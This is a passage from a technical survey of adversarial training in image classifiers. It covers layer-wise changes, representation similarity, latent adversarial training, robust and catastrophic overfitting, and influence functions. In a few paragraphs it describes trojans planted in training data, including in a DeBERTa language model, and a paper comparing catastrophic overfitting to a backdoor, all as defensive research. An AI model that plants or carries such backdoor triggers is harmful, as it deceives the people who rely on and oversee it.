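The bound grows with the squared weights, so gradient descent on it shrinks every weight by the same fraction, as weight decay does. The theory therefore predicts equal shrinkage in all layers. If $\omega$ starts at 1, the weight variance falls linearly with training time, at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon\beta/N$. A different norm changes only the rate. The effect on the gradient compounds with depth, since the squared gradient is multiplied by $\omega^L$ after $L$ layers.

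Kumano and colleagues call a network trainable if the squared gradient neither vanishes nor explodes by the time it reaches the first layer. With a cutoff of 0.0001 of the squared gradient's original size, which they use in one comparison, a 20-layer network becomes untrainable after losing 37% of its weight variance, and a 40-layer network after losing 21%. Larger perturbation budgets speed up the loss of variance, and wider layers slow it down.

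Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, avoid this problem. They change the factor to $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$, which can't fall below 1 however small the weights become. The theorem for these residual networks assumes small starting weights, since otherwise the gradients could explode.

Kumano and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3. A plain 20-layer network of width 256 failed to fit the training data, but one of width 512 succeeded. In standard training, every depth and width they tried reached high accuracy. The theory also predicts that deeper networks lose capacity faster. Capacity here is measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how strongly the output responds to the weights. For a network of depth $L$ and width $N$, it starts out proportional to $L$ but falls at a rate proportional to $L^2/N$, so a deeper network needs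 much wider layers to maintain its capacity.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The theory assumes that the weights stay independent and Gaussian, which is plausible only early in training. It also assumes an effectively infinite width, although most of the formulas work well once the width exceeds about 1,000. For the ordinary loss, it makes the usual mean-field assumption that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass.

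The experiments confirm the shrinkage more clearly than its consequences. In a ten-layer network, the weight variance followed the formula but fell by at most about 0.1% in 2,000 steps. A 20-layer network could still train after a much larger drop, so something else may have stopped the narrow networks from learning. One possible cause is dead ReLU units, which Liu and colleagues saw in narrow networks with large budgets. Kumano and colleagues say they can't yet predict the boundary between trainable and untrainable networks.

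### What it means for a layer to change

Researchers can measure how much training changed a layer by how far its weights moved, how differently it represents the same images, or how much robustness the network loses after restoring the layer's old weights. These measures can disagree. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes both sets of weights substantially without affecting any prediction. A layer's representation can change even if its own weights stay fixed, because its inputs from earlier layers have changed. Restoring a layer's old weights can ruin a network just because the other layers have adapted to the new ones.

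Researchers first used the restoration test on standard networks to see which layers clean accuracy depends on. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that in VGG16, an older image network, the layers that could be reset to their starting weights with the least harm to accuracy had also changed least during training. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) ran the test on each convolutional layer of ResNet18 separately. Restoring earlier weights had little effect in most layers but a large effect in a few.

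### A first layer with three working filters

The clearest change to individual weights is in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, which are small enough to inspect by eye. In two adversarially trained copies with different random starts, only three of the 32 filters in the first layer had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Each output of such a filter depends on one pixel and is zero unless that pixel is brighter than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3, the attack can't affect the filter's output on pixels darker than 0.2, which include most of the black background.

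The second layer's weights were sparser and covered a wider range than in a standard network, and only the connections from the three working filters mattered. The output layer's weights looked much the same as after standard training, but its biases, the fixed amounts added to each class's score, were far from equal. The two robust copies had similar biases. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the networks had become less likely to predict the classes that are easiest to attack.

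These patterns alone did not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built them in by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image. The thresholds may also make a network look more robust than it is, because a filter that outputs zero has zero gradient, leaving PGD no direction to follow. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* found the same kind of filter in its MNIST networks, but no consistent link between the number of such filters and either robustness or hidden gradients.

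### Comparing representations

Larger networks have too many weights to inspect, so researchers compare their activations instead. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same set of images, with one row per image and the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

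where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and is close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared every pair of layers in standard and adversarially trained networks. They used wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. In the standard networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar representations, which differed from one block to another. In the adversarially trained networks, these blocks nearly vanished, and even distant layers had similar representations. The blocks faded further as the perturbation budget used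 in training increased. They interpret this as a loss of specialisation, and suggest that the harder task leaves the network with less spare capacity.

They also compared each layer's response to clean images with its response to adversarial versions of them. In standard networks, the two responses were similar in the early layers, up to a third of the network, then became less similar until their similarity score (CKA) was near zero at the end. In robust networks, they stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same difference between standard and robust networks for three learning schemes, two of which learn by comparing images with each other.

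Other comparisons in the same work suggest that adversarial training changes the early layers too. On clean images, the representations of standard and robust networks had little in common. On images built to attack a robust network, the two kinds of network already differed sharply just after the first layer. The early layers settled quickly in both standard and adversarial training, but they could still have settled on different representations. The first two of three blocks were close to their final form after ten epochs, except that the second took longer at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

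Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, disagree even about standard networks. They plotted the activations at single image positions using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. In a standard ResNet-50, clean and attacked images occupied visibly different regions after the first block and were almost completely separate after the fourth. Adversarial training made the two distributions nearly match at every depth.

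Both findings may be right. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a small but consistent shift. A map built from near neighbours can make the same shift look large. Cianfarani and colleagues mention that CKA can overlook components of a representation that matter for accuracy, though they got similar results with other measures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also found that both CKA and other measures support a related claim, that robust networks resemble one another. On ordinary images, however, more robust networks were not always more similar.

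### Retraining part of a network

A more direct test is to train some layers adversarially and leave the others unchanged. Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, randomly reinitialized the modules before or after a cut-off point, and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made a standard network much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean data removed its robustness and hardly affected its clean accuracy.

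As the cut-off moved through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer gave the largest gain and the benefit levelled off after the seventh. On ImageNet, the middle modules mattered too. The ImageNet test used only ResNet-50 and a one-step attack during training, a shortcut that can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) ran a similar experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from a standard ResNet-18, reset chosen blocks and trained only those blocks on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Updating the first block alone reduced both clean and robust performance, while updating later blocks did less harm. They argue that later layers can adapt to adversarial images by building on existing features.

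The two experiments differ in several ways. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, which helps preserve accuracy on clean images. They also retrained everything on one side of the cut-off, whereas Gowda and colleagues often retrained a single block between frozen neighbours. A reset early block has to learn features that the frozen later layers can use. These differences don't explain why late layers did so much better in one study than in the other, and the conflict remains unresolved.

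Gowda and colleagues also propose a training method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients and guides training with a slowly averaged copy of the network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 86.8% clean accuracy and 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.4% and 48.4% without either addition. Selective updating alone gave 81.3% and 49.1%, so clean accuracy improved only when they combined it with the averaged copy. This weakly supports their view that updating all the weights is the main problem.

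Smaller studies also give conflicting results. *Deep Defense* (2018) applied a robustness penalty to one layer at a time in LeNet, a small digit classifier, and got the best result from a fully connected layer near the end. *DeepProv* (2025) repaired trained networks instead of retraining them. Changing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 points on average, and early layers gave the largest gains. The size and type of network may therefore matter as much as the depth of the layer.

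### The most sensitive layer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, tested which layers of an adversarially trained ResNet18 are most vulnerable to changes in their weights. For one layer at a time, they searched for the most harmful change with a Euclidean length of at most 10% of that of the layer's weights. They kept the attacked images fixed during the search to save time. On CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the four blocks lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while the worst change to a layer in the fourth block lowered it by 53.0 points, nearly all of the network's robust accuracy.

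This seems to favour late layers, but the measure doesn't isolate robustness. A bad enough change near the output can scramble the class scores for any image, clean or attacked. It also describes the worst possible change, which ordinary training has no reason to make. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on clean images, the differences between layers nearly disappeared:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
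|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most sensitive layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least sensitive layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |

Fine-tuning the most sensitive layer lowered robust accuracy by about one point, no more than fine-tuning the two least sensitive layers together, which left robust accuracy at 52.47%. The result for the single least sensitive layer may also partly reflect selection, because Zhu and colleagues blended its old and new weights and chose the blend with the highest clean accuracy among those that kept robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the original.

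### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output using the mean and variance of the current minibatch, then multiplies and shifts the result by learned amounts. If a minibatch mixes clean and attacked images, both are normalised with the same mean and variance. For example, if a channel averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, an equal mix has a mean of 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. Some training methods therefore keep separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images and share the remaining weights. The drawback is that the right set of statistics for a new image depends on whether it has been attacked, which is unknown when the network is used.

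Gowda and colleagues took a network trained on clean data, switched it to adversarial training with their selective method, and found larger updates in the normalisation layers than in the convolutional ones. Among the convolutional layers, the middle ones changed most. The two types of layer are hard to compare, because one normalisation weight rescales a whole channel, while one convolutional weight is only a small part of a filter.

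### Attacking the hidden layers

An attack can also start partway through the network. In latent adversarial training, the attacker leaves the input alone and perturbs the activations of a chosen hidden layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part $f$, which produces those activations, and a second part $g$, which turns them into an output:

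$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The closer the perturbed layer is to the output, the fewer layers learn from perturbed activations. In the layers after the perturbation, $g$, both the activations and the error signal change, as in ordinary adversarial training, while in the earlier layers, $f$, only the error signal changes.

An attacker who perturbs a hidden layer has options that an input attacker lacks, because the layer can take values that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues hope that training against hidden-layer attacks will protect a model from failures its developers did not anticipate. They tested this with held-out attacks and with trojans, which are triggers they planted in the training data to cause a chosen error. They then trained the models further on clean data while perturbing the inputs, perturbing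 the hidden activations or adding random noise to the hidden layer.

In the image classification experiments, which used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, latent training perturbed the activations after the last residual block, close to the output. Each method was run with several budgets and scored by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training, both on 18 held-out attacks and on trojans triggered by an image patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%.

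For text classification, latent training perturbed layer 3 of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 24 layers. The comparison method perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input, because gradients can't change words smoothly. Latent training did better by only 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on trojans. Layer 3 is close to the embeddings, so the two methods perturbed the model in nearly the same place. In some language-model experiments, both kinds of training made the model more susceptible to its trojans.

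Casper and colleagues chose the layers by trying several and keeping those that gave high clean and robust performance. This gives latent training an extra setting to tune, which may explain part of its advantage. Earlier, *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) added adversarial noise to several hidden layers of VGG-16 at once. Adding noise to the first few layers improved robustness, but adding it to more layers did not keep improving it. The best layer to perturb ranged from near the input to near the output, depending on the network and the failures the researchers wanted to prevent.

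## Why can robustness fall as adversarial training goes on?

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs for too long. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test images over many epochs while it keeps rising on training images. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks.

### Robust overfitting

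Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout the run. They reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. In standard training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving long after the network has fitted its training set.

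They found the same pattern on all four datasets they tried. The table gives their results under maximum-norm budgets.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, they continued training networks that other researchers had released, and the final accuracy varied a lot between epochs. Under Euclidean budgets, the fall was 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet.

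The sudden cut in the learning rate affects when the decline starts, but it isn't the underlying cause. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly, robust accuracy still declined, though more smoothly, and its peak was lower. Network size doesn't explain the decline either. Wider networks were generally more robust, both at their best and at the end of training, but networks of every width ended significantly below their best robust accuracy.

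The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, checked robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the weights from the epoch that scored highest. With a ResNet18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, close to the 53.3% of the run's best epoch on those images. Other common remedies did worse when networks trained to the end: penalties on the weights gave at most 47.0%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and blanking out a patch of each image gave 51.2%. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by a standard classifier, robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best epoch, but it varied so much between epochs that the last five averaged 52.9%.

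Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES's reported robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and number of attack steps.

Robust overfitting remains a problem in recent work. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) report a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) reduced the drop in robust accuracy to about half a point by replacing the usual labels with the predictions of a carefully chosen robust network. Researchers can largely prevent robust overfitting in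 some settings, but they still disagree about its cause.

### Can a network memorise adversarial examples?

One explanation is that the network starts to memorise individual training images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network has the capacity to do this under attack in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which contain no general pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image. With a wide residual network and a budget of 8/255, PGD training failed to fit the labels, but TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise them, but whether it did so depended on the training method.

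Unlike PGD training, TRADES includes the ordinary loss on clean images. In the first 25 epochs of TRADES, clean accuracy on the random labels began to rise while robust accuracy did not, so the network memorised the clean images first. PGD training has to fit the attacked images from the start, when its gradients change abruptly as the weights change. Dong and colleagues prove a bound on these changes that contains a term proportional to the budget, like the one Liu and colleagues derived. When Dong and colleagues began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the PGD loss, PGD training also succeeded on random labels.

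*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* argues that true labels can act like noisy ones. The standard label puts all the probability on one class, but some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and a less confident answer would be more appropriate for their attacked versions. To reach full confidence on these images, the network has to memorise them. As support, the paper reports that robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation budget was small, and that two networks with different random starts had difficulty with the same training images. A penalty on overconfident predictions also removed most of the robust overfitting.

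This evidence is suggestive, but experiments with random labels show only what a network can memorise, and a real run might lose robustness for another reason. The two networks' agreement shows that some images are consistently hard, but it does not show that their labels are wrong or too confident.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that fits noisy labels can have a lower robust loss on training data than on test data. For squared loss, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ keeps any model's expected test loss at or above $\sigma^2$. Suppose a model fits the unperturbed training data with loss $R$, and a Euclidean perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change its output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Its robust training loss is then at most $(\sqrt{R} + L\varepsilon)^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and $L\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robust training loss is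 at most 0.105, while the expected robust test loss is at least 0.2. But this gap could open because the training loss falls while the test loss stays the same, so the theorem doesn't explain why robustness on test images gets worse.

### Hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study hard examples, which a network misclassifies for much of its training. They prove that, for a linear classifier, an attack increases the difference in gradient size between a hard example and an easy one, and that a larger attack budget increases it further.

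Suppose an attack lowers every margin by 1. For a hard example with a margin of 0.5, the probability of the wrong label, which scales the gradient, rises from 0.38 to 0.62. For an easy example with a margin of 5, it rises from 0.007 to 0.018. The easy example's gradient grows more in proportion but stays tiny. The gap between the two examples' probabilities widens from 0.37 to 0.60, so the hard example has more influence on the weights in adversarial training.

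One study compared the hardest and easiest 10,000 training images in CIFAR-10. As the perturbation budget rose from 0 to 8/255, the average prediction error, used as an approximation of gradient size, grew significantly on the hard images but changed little on the easy ones. When the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images, while robust accuracy on the easy training images did not change.

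They also retrained networks on parts of the dataset. The table shows the results of adversarial training.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the easiest 10,000 | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the hardest 10,000 | 19.92% | 8.68% |

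Networks adversarially trained on only the hardest images did slightly worse under attack than random guessing, which would get 10% right. Standard training on the same images reached 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as high as with the easiest 10,000. The hard images therefore contain useful patterns, but adversarial training can't use those patterns to make a network robust on new images.

Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when trained on them, and 0% otherwise. This gap is partly due to Lee and colleagues selecting images that networks tend to get wrong. In a test that avoids this problem, they gave these images random labels. Robust accuracy on test images barely changed, so the correct labels had contributed little to robustness.

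Removing the hard images raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points, whereas Rice and colleagues saw it fall by 8.2 points during training. The figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that hard examples explain only part of the decline. Removing more than about 20% of the images began to cancel the benefit, so the images do not divide neatly into useful and harmful ones. Making the labels of hard examples less confident gave a similar gain in robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

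Lee and colleagues also offer a theory in which more hard examples always reduce robustness. They assume that each hard example contains a feature that is strong during training but weak in new images. Most of the conclusion follows directly from this assumption, so the retraining experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Robust features that a network cannot learn

Hard examples may be hard because the network is too limited to learn their robust features. Lee and Chung looked for CIFAR-10 training images that adversarial training never learns. For each architecture, they trained 60 models, using six methods with ten random starts each, and used the version of each model from its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 images. The number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large wide residual network.

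A larger network with the same labels gets most of the hard examples right, which weakens the idea that they are mainly examples with bad labels. Label noise could still explain some of the images that the largest network misses.

Their theory describes how such images could harm a two-layer network. Each training image contains one robust feature and several patches of random noise. The network can learn the feature in most images, but in a few the feature is one that it cannot represent. Training then goes through three stages:

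1. The network learns the feature it can represent. The images that contain it become easy, and their gradients shrink.
2. The remaining images still produce large gradients. The network can't use their robust feature, so it fits their noise instead.
3. The weights now respond to the memorised noise, and an attacker can add a similar pattern to a new image.

Memorising noise could do damage that appears mainly under attack. Suppose one filter has memorised a noise patch of 3,072 numbers, so that it gives a response of 1 to that patch. A new patch of random noise is nearly at right angles to the old one and typically gives a response of about 0.02. But an attacker who shifts every number by one standard deviation of the noise, matching the sign of its weight, changes the response by about 0.8. A new image can therefore keep its correct clean prediction while becoming much easier to attack.

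Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error approaches zero if there are no unlearnable images, but stays at about one half or more if there are a few. To test this on CIFAR-10, they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. The more images they replaced, the more severely PGD training overfitted.

They also studied distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's predictions. They compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images, but by only 0.53 points with one that was uncertain about them. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. The teachers may also have differed in their predictions on other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the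 effect of the unlearnable ones. However, a wider comparison of public models found that teachers with more uncertainty on such images tended to produce more robust students.

The theory also simplifies the attack by letting the attacker change only the patch that contains the feature during training, not the noise. Real PGD training also perturbs the noise, which might discourage the network from relying on it. Rice and colleagues found a significant gap at every width, although larger networks have fewer unlearnable images and so might be expected to overfit much less. A few such images may be enough to cause overfitting, as the theorem suggests, or larger networks may memorise more easily.

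### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues think the network loses useful features as training makes it more certain of the training labels. Wheels, for example, help distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for trucks, which have wheels too. Early in training, using wheels lowers the robust loss. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on details that only cars have, even though wheels still help it classify new images under attack.

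They measured how much classes share features using the network's last layer. For each class, they multiplied every feature by its weight in that class's score and averaged the results over attacked test images. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of classes and added up the positive values. On CIFAR-10, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the decline was from 0.28 to 0.10. They saw the same decline on other datasets and in a vision transformer, but almost none when the perturbation budget was only 2/255 or when the network learned from a teacher's predictions.

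Their linear model shows why training might undervalue shared features. It has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. All the features have the same average strength $\mu$ and the same random variation $\sigma$. The loss depends only on the strongest rival class, and there is a penalty on large weights. Working out the minimum gives weights in the ratio

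$$w_{\text{own}} : w_{\text{shared}} \;=\; (\mu - 2\varepsilon) \;:\; \Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\Big)$$

with the shared weight at zero if the second bracket is negative. A class's own feature helps against both rivals, while each shared feature helps against only one, so the weaker of its two shared features determines the loss. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the shared weight is less than a third of the other. Above a budget of about 0.36, it is zero. Wei and colleagues prove that robust accuracy would be higher if the two weights were equal, because using more features averages out their random variation.

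This model compares the solutions at different budgets. It doesn't describe a network that learns shared features and then drops them. The experiments also don't show whether losing shared features causes the drop in robustness or results from it. Wei and colleagues measured similarity on attacked test images, so similarity might fall simply because more attacks succeed. A stronger test would preserve shared features, change nothing else, and check whether robustness still declined.

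Wei and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell less with larger attack budgets, by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. If attacks make hard examples harder, one might expect the opposite. Wei and colleagues argue that networks trained with very large budgets learn fewer shared features and so have fewer to lose. But these networks also have less robustness to lose. Each fall is between 10% and 12% of peak robust accuracy, so the pattern doesn't clearly favour one explanation.

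The explanations are also compatible. Once a network has fitted the easy images, it may drop shared features as it memorises the hard ones. The evidence that particular training images contribute to the fall in robustness is stronger than the evidence about shared features, because researchers changed which images the network trained on and measured the effect.

### How a one-step attack stops working

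Catastrophic overfitting usually occurs in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using FGSM instead of PGD. Early in training, while the loss is still nearly linear within the perturbation budget, training on FGSM examples also improves robustness to PGD.

But FGSM tests only one point per image, so the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust throughout the budget or by lowering the loss only at that point. In the second case, the loss may rise and then fall along the attack direction.

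Suppose the loss is $0.1 + 4s(1-s)$ after a fraction $s$ of the full step. The loss increases at first, so FGSM moves forward, but the full step ends where the loss is again 0.1. The loss peaks at 1.1 halfway there. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget would reach this peak and stop. FGSM training misses it, so the next update does nothing to remove it, and further training can distort the loss surface more without any penalty.

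The collapse can be very fast. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an FGSM training run in which validation accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The network still resisted FGSM, and there was no consistent warning sign in the training logs. The paper analyzed weights saved every 100 batches and found that they were drifting in a direction not reflected in the training loss. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy against FGSM even rises rapidly during the collapse.

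That rise suggests that the FGSM perturbation may reveal the correct label, because the attack uses that label to calculate the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In both cases, the network overfits to a specific pattern in its training inputs.

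### Early layers and concentrated gradients

The distortion seems to begin near the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier layers changed sooner and more severely than later ones. It attributes this to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which are enough to resist a one-step attack but don't make the network robust to other attacks. Its proposed remedy, also the subject of *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), is to perturb the weights during training by amounts that depend on the layer. This disrupts the shortcuts and prevents the collapse. The remedy's success supports the explanation, although perturbing the weights could also help by making the loss less sharp.

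Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look instead at the gradient that FGSM uses. They measure how many input coordinates contribute meaningfully to a gradient $g$ with a version of the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio equals the number of inputs, $d$, if all entries of $g$ have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. If a CIFAR-10 gradient had 100 equal entries and the other 2,972 were almost zero, the ratio would be about 100 and the angle about 80 degrees. FGSM would still change all 3,072 inputs by the full budget, even though most of the signs came from near-zero entries.

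On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio and the entropy gap both dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. Both depend on how evenly the gradient is spread, but the entropy gap is harder to interpret. It is zero for a perfectly even gradient, so a lower value doesn't by itself mean that the gradient is more concentrated. The timing of these drops also doesn't establish that concentrated gradients cause the collapse in robustness.

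Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that training with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 collapsed, while training with a Euclidean budget of 32/255 did not. The two attacks differ in size as well as shape. The FGSM perturbation under the maximum-norm budget has a Euclidean length of 1.74, almost 14 times the Euclidean budget, so training with the Euclidean budget may have avoided collapse only because the attack was smaller.

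Their method adapts the attack to each image. When the gradient is concentrated, it gives less weight to inputs with small slopes, which moves the attack closer to a Euclidean one. They tested it on ImageNet with 50-step PGD. At a perturbation size of 6/255, plain FGSM training gave 48.55% clean accuracy but only 0.08% robust accuracy, while their method gave 48.61% and 19.79%. The best of the other one-step methods they compared, which adds noise to the images before the attack, reached 17.12% robust accuracy. Their method works without added noise, which supports their account of the gradients, but other remedies also work. *SORA* lists several, including random starts, penalties on abnormal adversarial examples and variable step sizes. Any of these could make the attack informative again without addressing the original cause.

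### Why the two failures are different

Robust overfitting is a growing gap between a model's accuracy on training images and on test images under the same kind of attack. Removing some training images or softening their labels can reduce it. Catastrophic overfitting is a gap between the model's accuracy under two different attacks, and changing the attack used in training can prevent it even with the same images and labels.

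Wei and colleagues found that the similarity between classes fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, compared with 9.0 after robust overfitting. They suggest that the loss of shared features contributes to both kinds of overfitting. But almost every attack succeeds after catastrophic overfitting, so the lower figure may only reflect the collapse in robustness.

Preventing the sudden collapse does not prevent the gradual decline. When Mehouachi and Jabari ran their method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robustness never collapsed, but it still declined slowly in the later epochs. Measuring robustness to PGD on validation images during training can reveal either problem, while FGSM can miss catastrophic overfitting because the network still resists that attack.

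## How is the influence of one adversarial example measured?

A single training image usually has far too small an effect to see in an accuracy figure. In the experiment on hard examples, removing 10,000 images from adversarial training let the model correctly classify 156 more of the 10,000 test images under attack, or one more for every 64 training images removed. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of a single image from gradients, using methods that they developed mostly for standard training.

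### Leaving one example out

The influence of a training example is the difference that removing it would make. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the weights that minimise it when the example $z = (x, y)$ is missing. The influence of $z$ on the weights is $\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta$. Its influence on a test example $z'$ is $L(\hat\theta_{-z}, z') - L(\hat\theta, z')$, which is positive if the model has a higher loss on $z'$ without $z$.

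Measuring influence directly for every CIFAR-10 training image would take 50,000 extra training runs. Even that would not be enough for a deep network, because two runs on identical data end at different weights if they start from different random weights.

In adversarial training, "one example" can mean an image or a single perturbed version of it. Each image gets a new perturbation every time the network sees it, so leaving out the image removes all its adversarial versions. Leaving out only the version from epoch 40 would barely change the final weights, since the versions from epochs 39 and 41 are nearly the same. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) note that leaving out one of several copies of an example likewise probably has no effect, although the copies matter together.

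### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from robust statistics that avoids retraining. Suppose we give $z$ a little extra weight $u$ in the average loss. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. The old gradient was zero at $\hat\theta$, so after a small move $\Delta$ the condition is approximately

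$$H\Delta + u\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z) = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ means setting $u = -1/n$, which gives

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss turns this into an estimate of the change in that loss:

$$L(\hat\theta_{-z}, z') - L(\hat\theta, z') \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z)$$

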